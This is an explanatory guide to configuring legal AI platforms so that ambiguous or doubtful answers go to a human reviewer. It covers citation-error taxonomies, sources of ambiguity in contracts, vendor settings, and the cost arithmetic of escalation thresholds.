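# Configuring legal AI tools to flag ambiguity to a human and to detect machine errors

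## How legal AI tools work, and where errors and ambiguity arise

Legal AI tools use large language models for legal work such as answering research questions, reviewing contracts, summarising documents and drafting court filings. A large language model is software trained on huge amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. Some tools are products for lawyers, such as those of LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns the research service Westlaw. Others are general chatbots like ChatGPT, which people without a lawyer also use. All of them sometimes hallucinate, meaning they state as fact something that is false or that their source does not support. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) counted more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations.

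Users can protect themselves by checking the output and by setting up the tool to send doubtful output to a person for a decision, which is called escalation. Escalation matters for both errors and ambiguity. Ambiguity arises when a question, text or rule supports more than one reasonable reading or lacks a fact needed to settle it. Errors and ambiguities enter at different points in a tool's work, and some can't be seen in the finished text.

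### From the request to the screen

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) asked several legal research products, among other questions, whether in the Sixth Circuit (a US regional federal appeals court) the Americans with Disabilities Act requires employers to accommodate a disability that makes commuting difficult. The tests ran in spring 2024 and the products have changed since, so the paper's examples illustrate kinds of failure, not current quality.

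Errors can start with the user's question, which is typed in ordinary language and may contain a mistake about the law. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) reports high hallucination rates on hand-written questions with a false premise. Magesh and colleagues had earlier found that most of the tools they tested corrected such premises quite well, but they used only 22 such questions. Users should therefore not rely on a tool to correct their mistakes about the law.

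The software then adds standing instructions, which the maker or the user writes once and which accompany every request. Magesh and colleagues wrote their own for the general model GPT-4, including the line "Do not hedge unless absolutely necessary", because they wanted concrete claims to compare with those of the legal products. In a law office, the same line would hinder anyone who wants doubtful points marked.

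Some newer tools add a planning step. According to Thomson Reuters' *What is Deep Research?*, the company's research assistant analyses the question, draws up a plan, picks databases and searches repeatedly while it builds an answer. LawNext's *Thomson Reuters Launches CoCounsel Legal with Agentic AI and Deep Research Capabilities* (2025) reported that users can review the plan before it runs. This could help them catch a search for the wrong issue. In one of the 2024 tests, a bar-exam question asked whether a court should grant an airline's motion to dismiss a suit over a plane crash. The issue was negligence, but the tool retrieved material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases.

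In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the tool first fetches documents and then writes an answer from them. Magesh and colleagues compare this to an open-book exam, because the model has the text of a decision in front of it and need not depend on what it retained from training. Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) built a typical version for general use in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*. Their software cuts documents into short passages and turns each into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It converts the question the same way, picks the passages whose lists are closest to the question's, reorders them with a second model, and sends the best few to the language model.

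Any of these operations can lose the text that matters. In one example, a passage described typhoons in "the country" without naming the Philippines, so a search about the Philippines missed it. Legal drafting makes this worse. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (de Martim, 2026) gives the example of an item in Brazil's constitution that names religious bodies and temples. The prohibition that protects them is in the article's opening clause, so a reader cannot tell the item's legal effect from its text alone.

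More broadly, he objects that similarity of wording is the wrong test for law, because what matters is whether a rule was in force, on which date and by what authority. An amending statute often gives the new words without the text they replace. For repeals that no statute declares outright, he wants the system to rely on an authoritative ruling or flag the point for human interpretation. His paper is theoretical and contains no tests, but the failures he describes do occur. In a case study in *Legal-DC* (2026), the search matched the word "responsibility" and missed the clause that answered the question. When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", Lexis+ AI relied on a source about moral turpitude, an unrelated term. For the commuting question, a passage from another circuit could look just as relevant as one from the Sixth.

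*StrucChunk* (2026) claims that no model can answer correctly if the search misses the relevant provision. That is a little too strong, since a model may have learned the rule in training, though its answer would still lack a proper source.

In the generation step, the model produces the answer piece by piece from the question, the instructions and the retrieved passages. The answer can be wrong even when the passages are good. In the 2024 tests, Westlaw's tool reversed the holding of *Robers v. United States*, a Supreme Court decision, and presented a defendant's statement as a court's ruling. *CanLegalRAGBench* (2026), a test on Canadian case law, reports on 25 unsupported claims from a condition in which the model did not depend on its own search. About 58% were hallucinations, including misapplied legal tests and confusion of general law with the law of one case. The rest were valid remarks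 that the documents did not contain. An error may start in retrieval, in generation or in both, so it is rarely possible to identify the cause from the wrong sentence alone. Das and colleagues found that most hallucinations were single wrong claims in otherwise supported answers.

A citation link can lead to a real case that doesn't support the claim it is cited for. Lexis+ AI presented a California decision, *Arturo D.*, as good law and cited *People v. Lopez*, the case that overruled it, as support. Because of errors like this, Magesh and colleagues count a false claim of support as a hallucination. LexisNexis used the term more narrowly when it promised "hallucination-free" linked citations, which meant little more than that the linked document exists.

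A missing citation can be worse. The team noticed Westlaw's tool relying on overruled cases without citing them. They suspected that the software added citations after writing the text and left out any case that carried a warning flag, but they could not inspect the product to confirm this. If they were right, a safeguard against bad law had removed the citations readers needed to check the claims most likely to be false.

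Finally, the tool shows the sources behind its answer. Thomson Reuters' *Skill*, a help page, describes a side panel with these sources and the relevant snippets. According to Thomson Reuters' *Deep Research*, the tool provides the actual wording of primary law with links to the full text. LexisNexis has added markers for citations that it cannot verify against its own sources, according to LawNext's *LexisNexis Expands Lexis with Protégé* (2026). These features make answers faster to check, but a positive symbol may cover something narrower than the reader assumes. In 2024, Lexis+ AI answered an abortion-law question with a standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overturned. The linked case, which only described *Casey*, was still good law and carried a positive symbol.

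### Errors in the text and errors of absence

*From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) divides AI drafting errors into two groups. Errors of commission are present in the output, such as an invented case or a misquoted source. Errors of omission leave out something that should be there, such as a controlling case or a material fact.

Liu and colleagues used real court filings to classify errors of commission in citations into five kinds, and they based their benchmark for citation-checking software on this taxonomy.

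| Kind of error | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent case | No real case matches the citation | "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", which a self-represented party cited in Nevada |
| Mismatched name | The name and the reference belong to different cases | *Boone v. Vinson*, 15 F.3d 1338; the reference belongs to *Cinel v. Connick* |
| Wrong page | The case is right, but the cited page does not support the point | 830 F.3d at 511 instead of 514 |
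| Altered quotation | The quoted words do not appear in the decision | "resides within those exclusions" for "falls within those carve-outs" |
| Misstated holding | The case exists but does not support the claim | *Blackwell v. Eskin*, cited for a rule on proving the exact defamatory words, which the decision does not address |

One citation can have several of these faults at once, and some take much more work to find than others. Looking up the reference exposes an invented case or a wrong name, provided the database is complete. Finding a wrong page number requires the paginated text, and finding an altered quotation requires a word-by-word comparison. To find a misstated holding, someone has to read and understand the decision. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) grades citation errors in a similar way: a swapped case is often visible at once, while a changed page number within the right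 case shows only when the reviewer opens that page.

None of the five kinds covers an authority that the tool left out. Checking the citations in a brief, whether by human or machine, does not reveal a missing case. Every citation can be real, accurate and on point even though the brief omits the decision that controls the outcome. Williams reports that a New York judge identified this as a major problem in AI-generated filings, which ignored controlling rulings of the state's Appellate Division.

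Some omissions are easy to notice because the question shows what is missing. In an example from Leung and colleagues, a user asked for the sentences of two named defendants and received only one. But a lawyer who asks for the law on a point cannot name a case she has never heard of, so she may not notice if the answer omits it. Williams concludes that the only way to find such an omission is to redo the tool's work. That seems right for legal research, where somebody would have to search again by another route.

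### Four sources of ambiguity

An output can also be doubtful without containing any mistake. Suppose a company uploads a supply agreement and asks a tool about it.

The user's question may be underspecified. For example, a user might ask, "What is the notice period?" when the agreement sets 30 days for ending the contract and 10 days for reporting defects. Either number could be correct, depending on which notice period the user means, and a short question back would settle it.

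A text may have two readings. For example, one clause allows either party "to terminate on 30 days' notice after the first year". This could mean that a party may send the notice only once the year is over, or that it may send the notice in month eleven so long as the contract runs for the full year. More context from the user about the question will not resolve the ambiguity, because it is in the clause itself. Somebody has to look at the rest of the agreement and the negotiations and judge which reading is right.

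The law may be unsettled. The agreement caps the supplier's liability for "all claims". The wording is clear, but the courts of the governing state have not decided whether such a cap covers gross negligence. Better retrieval would not help, because there is no ruling to find. Magesh and colleagues point out that for a novel or indeterminate question, there may be no documents that contain a definitive answer.

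A fact may also be missing. For example, a contract may let the buyer reject goods within ten days of delivery, but nothing in the file records the delivery date. The clause and the law are both clear, so the right output is a request for the date.

A tool can also create an ambiguity that the contract does not have. If the software gives the model a clause without the contract's definitions, terms such as "Affiliate" or "Business Day" become open to interpretation, even though they are clear to a person who has the whole agreement.

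### Why confident wording is a poor guide

A model can give an unqualified answer to any of the four questions about the supply agreement. If the search returns the 30-day clause but not the ten-day one, the model can't report that they conflict. It can also fail to report that information is missing. When a user asked how much a company had raised in December 2018, the system built by Leung and colleagues had passages about 2018 but none about fundraising. It answered that the company had raised nothing, when it should have answered that the documents did not settle the question.

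Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues (2026), in *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices*, go further and argue that unsettled questions trigger fabrication. They model a request for a brief that combines plain facts with an unresolved point of law. In their calculation, the output is correct for six steps and then switches to an invented case, just when the lawyer has started to trust it. The calculation uses a single, highly simplified component of a language model and numbers that the team assigned to each type of content. It shows how such a switch could happen but does not measure how often it happens in a real product.

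The opposite mismatch, in which a tool reports uncertainty although an answer is available, is as common in the examples. Lexis+ AI answered that the Eleventh Circuit had not definitively settled the test for causation in certain medical-leave cases. Magesh and colleagues identified a recent controlling decision, and the disagreement described in the answer came from older lower-court rulings. *Enhancing Legal LLMs through Metadata-Enriched RAG Pipelines and Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) documents both mismatches in one model. On one question, the model replied that the context was insufficient, although the retrieved text held a detailed timeline with the answer. On another, it tried to build an answer from unrelated treaty provisions.

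Checking software has the same weakness. Liu and colleagues' test included 132 genuine citations that a direct lookup in a free case database did not find. Their best-performing checker wrongly flagged a quarter of them and left another 33 pending or unclear. These results came from a gap in the database, and a lawyer with a paid subscription could have confirmed the cases.

### The terms for measuring doubt

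A confidence signal is any measure that people use to estimate how likely an output is to be right. It may be the probability the model assigned to its words, a percentage the model outputs when prompted for one, or the agreement between repeated answers to the same question.

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy. A tool that gives a hundred answers with 90% confidence is well calibrated at that level if ninety are right, and overconfident if only sixty are. Williams also uses the word for the match between a lawyer's confidence in a tool and what the tool can do. Measuring either kind of calibration requires an agreed right answer, and the liability cap in the supply agreement does not have one yet.

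A threshold on this signal determines which answers a person reviews. With a threshold of 80%, an answer scored at 75% goes to a person and one scored at 85% passes. The rule's reliability depends on the signal's accuracy, and a high-scoring answer passes even if the question is ambiguous.

Two further measures, recall and precision, describe how well a check works. For example, a brief might have 100 citations, ten of them wrong. A checker flags 20 citations, eight of which are wrong. Its recall, the share of the errors that it finds, is eight out of ten, or 80%. Its precision, the share of its flags that are justified, is eight out of 20, or 40%. Low recall lets errors through, while low precision wastes the reviewer's time on sound citations and may teach her to ignore the flags. Calculating recall requires knowing the total number of errors. Researchers know it in a benchmark because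 they planted the errors or verified every item, but nobody knows it in a real brief. Neither measure counts an authority that the tool never found, because it is not among the 100 citations.

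## What users can set on current legal platforms

The documentation for Harvey and Legora, two widely used legal AI platforms, describes no setting for a threshold like the 80% in the example above. Harvey's *Using Review Tables* (2026) and Legora's *Tabular review* describe grids in which each row is a document and each column is a question the tool answers for every document. Neither guide lists a temperature setting, which controls how random a model's choice of words is.

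Users can choose the tool's sources, restrict its answers to a fixed list, write rules for contracts and assign results to a colleague. These settings are enough to send every answer labeled "unclear" to a person. Help pages and release notes show only that these features exist, and vendors rarely publish figures on how well they work.

### Who controls what

Harvey's documentation is the most detailed on this point. The table combines its review-table guide, *Overview of Admin Settings*, *Create a Playbook* and *Workspace History*. A playbook is a written set of positions and rules that the tool applies to each clause of a contract.

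| Control | Ordinary user | Administrator or playbook manager |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Picks from the sources available in the workspace | Switches sources on or off |
| Model | Picks one only if an administrator has enabled the selector | Enables models and decides who may use them |
| Instructions | Writes table instructions and column questions | Writes guidance for the whole workspace |
| Playbook | Runs it in strict or permissive mode | Writes and edits the rules |
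| Records | Sees the history of each table cell | Views, exports and, with the right permission, deletes the workspace's history |

Harvey decides much of the rest. The software picks the model by default, according to the company's guide to choosing one (Harvey, 2026). It also splits a request into smaller tasks and combines the results, according to the company's overview of its models (Harvey, 2026). Harvey added five models on a single day in October (Harvey, *Release Notes*, 2026), so a tool that an office tested in September may behave differently in November.

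Before CoCounsel, Thomson Reuters' AI assistant, starts a review, the lawyer selects the documents, names the concepts that matter and picks a type of review, according to the company's *Ethical requirements*. She can choose, for example, a word-by-word review of every document or a broader analysis of trends across a larger set. Trend analysis is the wrong choice for finding the one contract with an unusual clause, and a later flag is unlikely to make up for that mistake.

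### Sources and jurisdiction

CoCounsel administrators decide which sources people can reach through its Knowledge Search. Thomson Reuters' *Manage Knowledge Search with the Search Admin tool* explains that administrators can also limit a document store such as SharePoint to particular sites or folders. This lets a firm keep old drafts and abandoned templates out of the results.

Harvey now turns on all available public sources by default, according to its *Release Notes*, and an administrator who wants a narrower set has to switch the others off. The tool orders the list of sources by factors such as the user's general location and recent usage, which may not reflect the law that governs the case. A lawyer in Berlin working on a New York contract should therefore choose the source herself and name the governing law in her question.

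Harvey's *Roadmap* listed some controls that were still only planned: sources that a firm builds from its own approved data, more control over which websites the tool searches, and reusable style guides that adapt answers to a jurisdiction. The dates were estimates, and several of the features were for early-access customers first.

Thomson Reuters' *CoCounsel Core Monthly Release Notes June 2025* (2025) describe AI Jurisdictional Surveys, a separate CoCounsel product for comparing statutes and regulations between states. A user whose question depends on case law, such as the earlier one about whether a liability cap covers gross negligence, would need to search elsewhere.

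A tool can also decline a question when it lacks the right source. In June 2025 Harvey added suggested next steps for users who asked about unsupported sources. Its *Release Notes* (2025) gave US case law as an example of such a source. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard uses a stricter version in AGPT, its own AI tool. Michael Kennedy of the firm told Joanna Goodman of the *Law Society Gazette* that AGPT has no link to LexisNexis or Thomson Reuters. When someone asks it a legal question, it replies that it lacks access to the information needed and points to the firm's research page. This rule is blunt, but the tool only has to identify a legal question, which is presumably easier than detecting an error in its own answer.

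### Instructions and permitted answers

In Harvey's review tables, a user can write standing instructions for the whole table, such as how to treat redacted text. Updated instructions apply only to columns generated afterwards, so a table can contain answers produced under two sets of rules. By contrast, Legora's *What is Tabular Review* states that changing a column's name, format or question automatically reruns that column. Even renaming a column can therefore change answers that someone has already checked, unless that person has locked the cells.

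Users can attach a reference document, such as the firm's standard agreement, to a Harvey column, and the tool will use it for every row. They can also add a column that depends on an earlier answer. Harvey's *Conditional Columns* gives an example in which the user asks in the first column whether a clause exists, and in the second for more detail if the answer is yes.

The most useful control for ambiguity is the list of permitted answers, because without an "unclear" option the tool has to put a doubtful clause under another label. Column types in Harvey's Vault include "classify", which picks from a set of labels, and "verbatim", which extracts text word for word. Legora has similar types called Tag and Verbatim. It also offers a yes/no format, which is a poor choice when an agreement may not address the question or may have two readings.

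General chatbots have no such columns by default, but a user can type the same restrictions into the request. The *Tabular Review* prompt in Agnostic Skills for Legal, an anonymous collection, allows each table cell to be marked as answered, not present, unclear or in need of review. For legal research, the law firm Steptoe recommends telling the model to retrieve the full text of every source it cites, then check each quotation and claim against that text. The model might not follow these instructions.

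Chatbots' administrative settings mostly serve purposes other than flagging doubtful answers, such as managing access and costs. For example, Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) for its chatbot, Claude, describe new security and access controls for large organisations and a way to track spending by client-matter number.

### Playbook rules and what their flags mean

A Harvey playbook can set preferred, fallback and unacceptable positions on each point. In an example from Harvey's *Managing Playbooks* (2026), a company prefers payment within 30 days, may accept 45, and refuses anything after 90. The software first checks the clause for unacceptable terms. If it finds none, it compares the clause with the preferred and fallback positions. It marks the clause "Acceptable" if the preferred position is closest, "Needs Review" if a fallback is closest, and "Unacceptable" if the clause resembles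 neither.

"Needs Review" therefore means that the clause resembles a compromise the company might accept, not that the model was unsure. An ambiguous clause can get a clean result, because the procedure looks for the closest match and has no category for clauses with two readings. Suppose a contract requires payment "30 days after approval of the invoice" but sets no deadline for approval. The software could match this to the 30-day position and mark it acceptable, even though the supplier might wait months for its money. A playbook author who has seen this problem can add a fallback for payment periods that start with the customer's approval, and the clause should then go to a person.

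Since May 2026, users have also been able to choose how strictly Harvey applies the positions. According to Harvey's *Playbook Review Updates* (2026), strict mode insists on the preferred terms and flags fallbacks, while permissive mode accepts fallbacks and produces fewer flags. The choice therefore sets a negotiating stance rather than the tool's sensitivity to errors. Permissive mode can also remove a check that the firm wanted. Harvey's sample guidance, for example, lets staff accept 45 days only with a vice-president's approval, and an office with such a rule has reason to be wary of permissive mode.

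The same release added "escalation flags", which mark provisions that no playbook rule covers. Harvey tells users to review these provisions manually. The flags are useful because a playbook's author can't foresee every clause. The author can also mark a clause as required, and the software will then report its absence as unacceptable.

CoCounsel also has playbooks, which contain preferred clause language and rules for flagging issues, according to Thomson Reuters' *Create a playbook*. When the creator shares a playbook with the organisation, colleagues can read it but not change it, so they can't loosen a rule to get a contract approved.

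Less public information is available on Spellbook and Ironclad, two other contract tools. Sacra's *Playbooks Turn Spellbook Into Gatekeeper*, a market analysis, reports that both review contracts against playbooks, Spellbook inside Microsoft Word and Ironclad from the system where a company stores its contracts, but it does not establish which settings a user can change. In *When to Trust Legal AI*, Melli (2025), vice-president for AI at LegalOn, which also makes contract-review software, advises buyers to ask whether a tool can trigger human review automatically for edge cases. The article does not say whether LegalOn's own software can do this. Melli also warns that easy tasks inflate accuracy figures, and that 98% on simple edits is not impressive.

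### Flags for low confidence

Luminance, another maker of contract software, comes closest to advertising a true confidence flag. Its article *Human-in-the-Loop Won't Save You* describes several models that work in parallel, a "Panel of Judges" that picks the most reliable interpretation, and a verifier that checks claims and citations. The company says the system flags output when confidence is low. The article is marketing, and it does not specify the confidence level that triggers a flag or describe a way for users to change it. It also gives no error rate, so buyers cannot tell how many wrong answers go unflagged.

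Harvey's *Review Cells Improvements* announced "confidence levels in each output", with early access from 9 March, but Harvey seems to have postponed them. When the update came out on 1 April, Harvey's *Review Table Cell Improvements* (2026) listed the model's reasoning and a citation for each sentence, but no confidence levels. An engineering post, Harvey's *Rebuilding the Review Algorithm to Increase Accuracy and Speed*, describes confidence-based scoring as a future plan. None of the review table entries in Harvey's *Release Notes* (2026), which run from February to November, mentions a score.

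In the engineering post's evaluation, contract attorneys compared answers from the old and new versions side by side and preferred the new version four times as often as the old. For credit agreements and trial exhibits, the ratio was seven to one. The main reason they gave was analytical depth, because they liked to see the reasoning. This preference does not show how many of the answers were wrong. The post reports that citation accuracy also improved but gives no rate.

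Thomson Reuters reports in an article that a team regularly audits CoCounsel's outputs against known correct answers, but the article does not include the results. The company's Quick Check looks for citations that mischaracterise a case and for quotations that differ from the source. In announcing an alliance with Harvey, LexisNexis (2025) described answers from Protégé, its AI assistant, as validated through Shepard's, its service for tracing how later courts have treated a case. Neither the article nor the announcement gives an error rate for these checks or mentions a threshold that users can set, though such short pieces could omit one. Some software for litigation document review does let lawyers choose a cut-off for relevance scores.

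Settings for clarifying questions are even harder to find. The table guides from Harvey and Legora describe no setting that makes the tool ask for clarification when a question is underspecified. Legora's guide instead advises users to write clearer prompts. Harvey has a related safeguard for one type of filing. In October 2026 it released a workflow that drafts a motion to dismiss from LexisNexis case law, and the user must approve the research plan before drafting begins. As with CoCounsel's research plan, this helps only if the user reads the plan.

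### Review, approval and logs

Once a table is full, users can review the answers. Harvey's *How to Comment, Edit, Verify, and Track Activity in Review Table Cells* (2026) explains that users can correct an answer, mark it as verified, add a coloured flag or comment, and assign rows to a named colleague. Each cell's history shows who did what and when. Legora lets users mark cells as reviewed, and its *Product Updates* describe a similar record of comments and changes.

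These records don't show whether the person who clicked had read the clause. Harvey users can verify many rows in one action, and those green cells look the same as cells that a lawyer checked one by one. A firm that wants a green cell to show that a lawyer checked the answer needs its own rule, for example that nobody may bulk-verify answers about liability.

Approval steps also apply to the tools users build. Since October 2026, Harvey users can run a custom agent, a reusable set of instructions for a task, as soon as they save it. The agent needs an administrator's approval only for the levels of sharing the firm has chosen. A lawyer can therefore rely on her own untested agent for months without anyone else seeing its instructions.

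On-screen reminders are even weaker. Goodman reports on a 2026 insolvency case in which a junior lawyer at Pinsent Masons submitted inaccurate material to the court even though an AI tool had repeatedly displayed reminders to check citations against authoritative sources.

### A worked review of confidentiality agreements

Suppose a company wants to check 200 confidentiality agreements in Harvey. It sets Harvey to answer each question with "yes", "no", "not mentioned" or "unclear", and Priya Shah, a senior lawyer, decides every answer marked "unclear". The company, clauses and outputs are invented, and nobody has tested how often this configuration gives the right label.

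The person who sets up the table enters the instructions first, because they do not affect existing columns. Each question then gets a classify column for the answer, a verbatim column for the quotation and a free-response column for the competing readings. A fourth column gives the reviewer's name. In Legora, the first three would be Tag, Verbatim and Text. The instructions read:

> Use only this agreement, including its definitions, schedules and amendments. Do not rely on what such agreements usually provide.
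>
> Answer: Choose one label. Choose "Yes" or "No" only if the wording settles the question and supports a single reasonable reading. Choose "Not mentioned" if no provision addresses the question. Choose "Unclear" if the wording supports more than one reasonable reading, if two provisions conflict, or if the answer depends on a fact that the agreement does not give.
>
> Quotation: Copy the exact words that support the label and give the clause number. If two provisions conflict, copy both. For "Not mentioned", leave this blank.
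>
> Competing readings: Complete this only for "Unclear". State each reading and the answer it would give in one sentence. If a fact is missing, name it. Do not choose between the readings.
>
> Reviewer: For "Unclear", write "Priya Shah". Otherwise leave this blank.

Two questions about the same agreement might produce these results:

| Column | Passed | Escalated |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Must the recipient return or destroy the information when the agreement ends? | Must employees sign an undertaking before they see the information? |
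| Answer | Yes | Unclear |
| Quotation | Clause 6: "On termination, the Recipient shall return or destroy all Confidential Information." | Clause 3: "The Recipient may disclose Confidential Information to employees and advisers who have signed an undertaking." |
| Competing readings | | (1) Both employees and advisers must sign, so the answer is yes. (2) Only advisers must sign, so the answer is no. |
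| Reviewer | | Priya Shah |

Harvey's guide describes assignment as a manual step, so a colleague has to sort the answers, select the rows marked "Unclear" and assign them to Shah. Having her name in the last row does not send them to her. An assignment covers the whole row, so a coloured flag on the doubtful cell shows her where to look. She then reads clause 3 with the rest of the agreement and any record of the negotiations. She changes the answer to yes or no, gives her reasons in a comment, and verifies and locks the cell. A comment is better than one of Harvey's manual-input columns because the contents of those columns do not appear in verification trails.

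Each column runs its own prompt, so the quotation may come from a different clause than the one the answer is based on. Making the quotation column depend on the answer column should reduce this risk, but someone still needs to compare the two. The model also chooses the label, so if it identifies only one reading of clause 3, it will answer "Yes" or "No" and Shah will never receive the question. Tests of whether models recognise ambiguous texts give some indication of how often this happens.

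"Not mentioned" answers are especially suspect because they come with no quotation to check. The tool gives the same answer whether it overlooked a clause or correctly found none. Harvey's reasoning panel helps a little, since it shows where in the document the software looked. For questions where a gap in the agreement would harm the company, such as whether trade secrets are protected after the agreement ends, the company could also send every "Not mentioned" to Shah.

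A small trial can reveal badly written instructions before the tool applies them to all 200 agreements. According to a November entry in Harvey's *Release Notes* (2026), users can preview a prompt on the first ten rows, and Legora runs the top ten rows first by default. Ten ordinary agreements may not contain an ambiguous clause, so the company should include among the first ten one agreement with a known ambiguity and one that lacks a clause the questions ask about.

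Someone without a legal platform can paste the same instructions into a chatbot, together with one agreement and the questions. The chatbot returns the answer, quotation and readings together, but the user has to keep their own record of the review. They also have to find and contact a reviewer themselves, because the chatbot will write a reviewer's name without contacting that person.

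## The arithmetic of sending uncertain outputs to a human

Reviewing every answer leaves a lawyer with little benefit from the tool, but skipping review means accepting all of its errors. The right amount of review depends on how often the answers are wrong, how many errors the reviewer catches, and how much harm a missed error does. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this problem to a 1970 paper by Chow, who worked out when a classifier should decline to answer if both errors and refusals count against it.

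### Coverage and selective risk

Coverage is the share of outputs that pass without escalation, and selective risk is the error rate among those that pass. Suppose a tool gives n answers. For each answer i, let gᵢ be 1 if it passes and 0 if it goes to a person, and let eᵢ be 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. Then:

coverage = (g₁ + … + gₙ) / n

selective risk = (g₁e₁ + … + gₙeₙ) / (g₁ + … + gₙ)

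*The Craft of Selective Prediction* (Santosh, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) applied these measures to models that predict from the facts of a case which rights the European Court of Human Rights found violated. If the confidence signal is informative, raising the threshold removes a larger share of the wrong answers than of the right ones, so selective risk falls as coverage falls. Plotting risk against coverage for every threshold gives the risk–coverage curve. An uninformative signal gives a roughly flat line, because the answers that pass the threshold are wrong about as often as the rest.

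Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it, where smaller is better. An office that has to pick one threshold will get more use from the highest coverage that keeps the error rate within its limit. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (Saka, 2026) reports this coverage for 200 cases from the same court. Using a score built from word frequencies, an office could pass 42% of the cases at 95% accuracy, or 57.5% at 90%. Using the raw confidence of Claude Opus 4.8, it could pass almost none at 95%. Saka, who works for the legal AI company JudicialMind, adjusted the scores on the same cases used to draw the curves, so new cases would probably give worse figures.

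Coverage and selective risk do not depend on what happens after escalation. They are the same whether the reviewer checks carefully or approves everything, so a decision about review must also consider other quantities.

### When a review is worth its cost

Let p be the chance that an answer is wrong, C the cost of an error that nobody catches, r the cost of a review, and d the chance that the reviewer catches an error if there is one. If the answer passes, the expected cost is p × C. If it goes to a person, the office pays r and still bears the cost of the errors the reviewer misses, which is p × (1 − d) × C on average. Escalation is cheaper when

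r + p × (1 − d) × C < p × C

which simplifies to

p × d × C > r

The left side is the average loss that a review prevents. Dividing both sides by d × C gives the cut-off for escalation, r / (d × C), which p must exceed.

Some versions of the rule leave out d. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) proves that a perfectly calibrated model keeps costs lowest by escalating whenever its confidence is below 1 − r / C, and Saka arrives at the same threshold. Both in effect assume that the reviewer catches every error. Lonkar's theoretical paper, *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), treats reviewers as fallible. It also includes the possibility that the reviewer may change a correct answer into a wrong one, which even the formula with d leaves out.

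The cost of a review is fairly easy to estimate. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), which deals with content moderation, multiplies review time by the reviewers' hourly rate. It estimates the cost of an error as the projected revenue lost when customers leave. A law office has no comparable figure, since a wrong answer about a contract might take ten minutes to correct or lose the client's whole claim. The office should therefore try several values of C and see whether the decision changes.

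### A worked example

In this invented example, a tool gives 1,000 answers about a set of contracts, and a confidence signal sorts them into three bands. A review costs $10, a missed error costs $500, and the reviewer catches 80% of the errors she is shown. An answer is therefore worth reviewing if its chance of being wrong is above a cut-off of 10 / (0.8 × 500), or 2.5%.

| Confidence | Answers | Error rate | Errors | Loss prevented per review |
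|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 700 | 1% | 7 | $4 |
| Medium | 200 | 5% | 10 | $20 |
| Low | 100 | 30% | 30 | $120 |

A $10 review pays for itself in the medium and low bands but not in the high one. The next table compares reviewing only the medium and low bands with the alternatives. Total cost is the cost of the reviews plus $500 for every error that remains.

| Answers reviewed | Coverage | Selective risk | Errors caught | Errors left | Total cost |
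|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 4.7% | 0 | 47 | $23,500 |
| Low band (100) | 90% | 1.9% | 24 | 23 | $12,500 |
| Low and medium bands (300) | 70% | 1.0% | 32 | 15 | $10,500 |
| 300 at random | 70% | 4.7% | about 11 | about 36 | about $20,900 |
| All 1,000 | 0% | undefined | about 38 | about 9 | $14,700 |

Escalating the two doubtful bands is the cheapest option. Reviewing everything would catch five or six more errors, worth $2,800, but the extra 700 reviews would cost $7,000. Reviewing 300 answers at random takes as much time as reviewing the doubtful 300 but catches about a third as many errors. The first 100 reviews save $11,000 and the next 200 save another $2,000, so an office that can afford to check only the low band still gets most of the savings.

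The cheapest option leaves fifteen errors. Seven passed without review, and the reviewer missed the other eight. The finished work therefore has an error rate of 1.5%, even though the selective risk is 1%.

*Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives a formula that links these figures:

selective risk = overall error rate × (1 − share of errors escalated) / (1 − share of answers escalated)

In the example, 40 of the 47 errors are in the escalated bands, so the result is 4.7% × (7/47) / 0.7, or 1%. The formula also helps in judging advertised figures, because the share of errors a system escalates means little without the share of answers it escalates. Saka's best system sent 96.3% of its would-be errors to a person, but it also sent 86% of all cases, and a random choice of that size would have included about 86% of the errors. The untuned version escalated 71% of the cases and 72% of the errors, so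 it was barely better than chance.

The order of review can change how many cases a human has to check. *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026) tested this in medicine, using a model to classify the treatment histories of 136 patients. To reduce errors to 5%, clinicians had to review 82% of the patients when they picked them at random, 62% when they started with those for whom the model's stated confidence was lowest, and 46% when they used a score designed for the purpose. These figures seem to count every reviewed case as corrected, so reviewers who make mistakes would need to check more.

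The legal platforms described above do not give users a confidence score for each answer, but an office can still group answers into bands by visible features, such as the question or the label. In the review of 200 confidentiality agreements, it could check a sample of the "Not mentioned" answers and use their error rate as p. At the costs in this example, sending all of these answers to the senior lawyer is justified if 5% are wrong but not if 1% are, unless an error about the clause would be expensive enough to raise C.

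The $10 review cost is probably the least realistic number here. For a lawyer whose time costs $300 an hour, it pays for two minutes, which may be enough to compare a quotation with a clause but not to read a court decision. A 20-minute review would cost $100 and raise the cut-off to 25%, so only the low band would go to the lawyer.

### What breaks the result

If the confidence signal is uninformative, every answer has a 4.7% chance of being wrong, whatever its score. Each review then prevents an average loss of $18.80, so the office should review everything, at a total cost of $14,700. The informative signal in the example is therefore worth $4,200. Tests are needed to show whether real signals come close to it.

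A signal can also rank answers correctly but give the wrong percentages. Suppose the tool reports the medium band's chance of error as 2% when it is 5%. The whole band then falls below the cut-off and passes, which raises the total cost from $10,500 to $12,500. *Act or Escalate?* proves that, if a model's confidence is consistently too high or too low, the expected cost grows with the size of the bias.

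If the reviewer is tired and catches 30% of errors instead of 80%, reviewing both doubtful bands costs $20,500 in total, nearly as much as having an alert reviewer check 300 answers at random. The cut-off rises to 6.7%, so the rule would drop the medium band, where her reviews now cost more than they save. Giving her fewer answers at a time, or putting the relevant clause next to each one, would usually be better than reviewing less. Experiments on how well people catch AI errors give a better estimate of d than the 80% assumed here.

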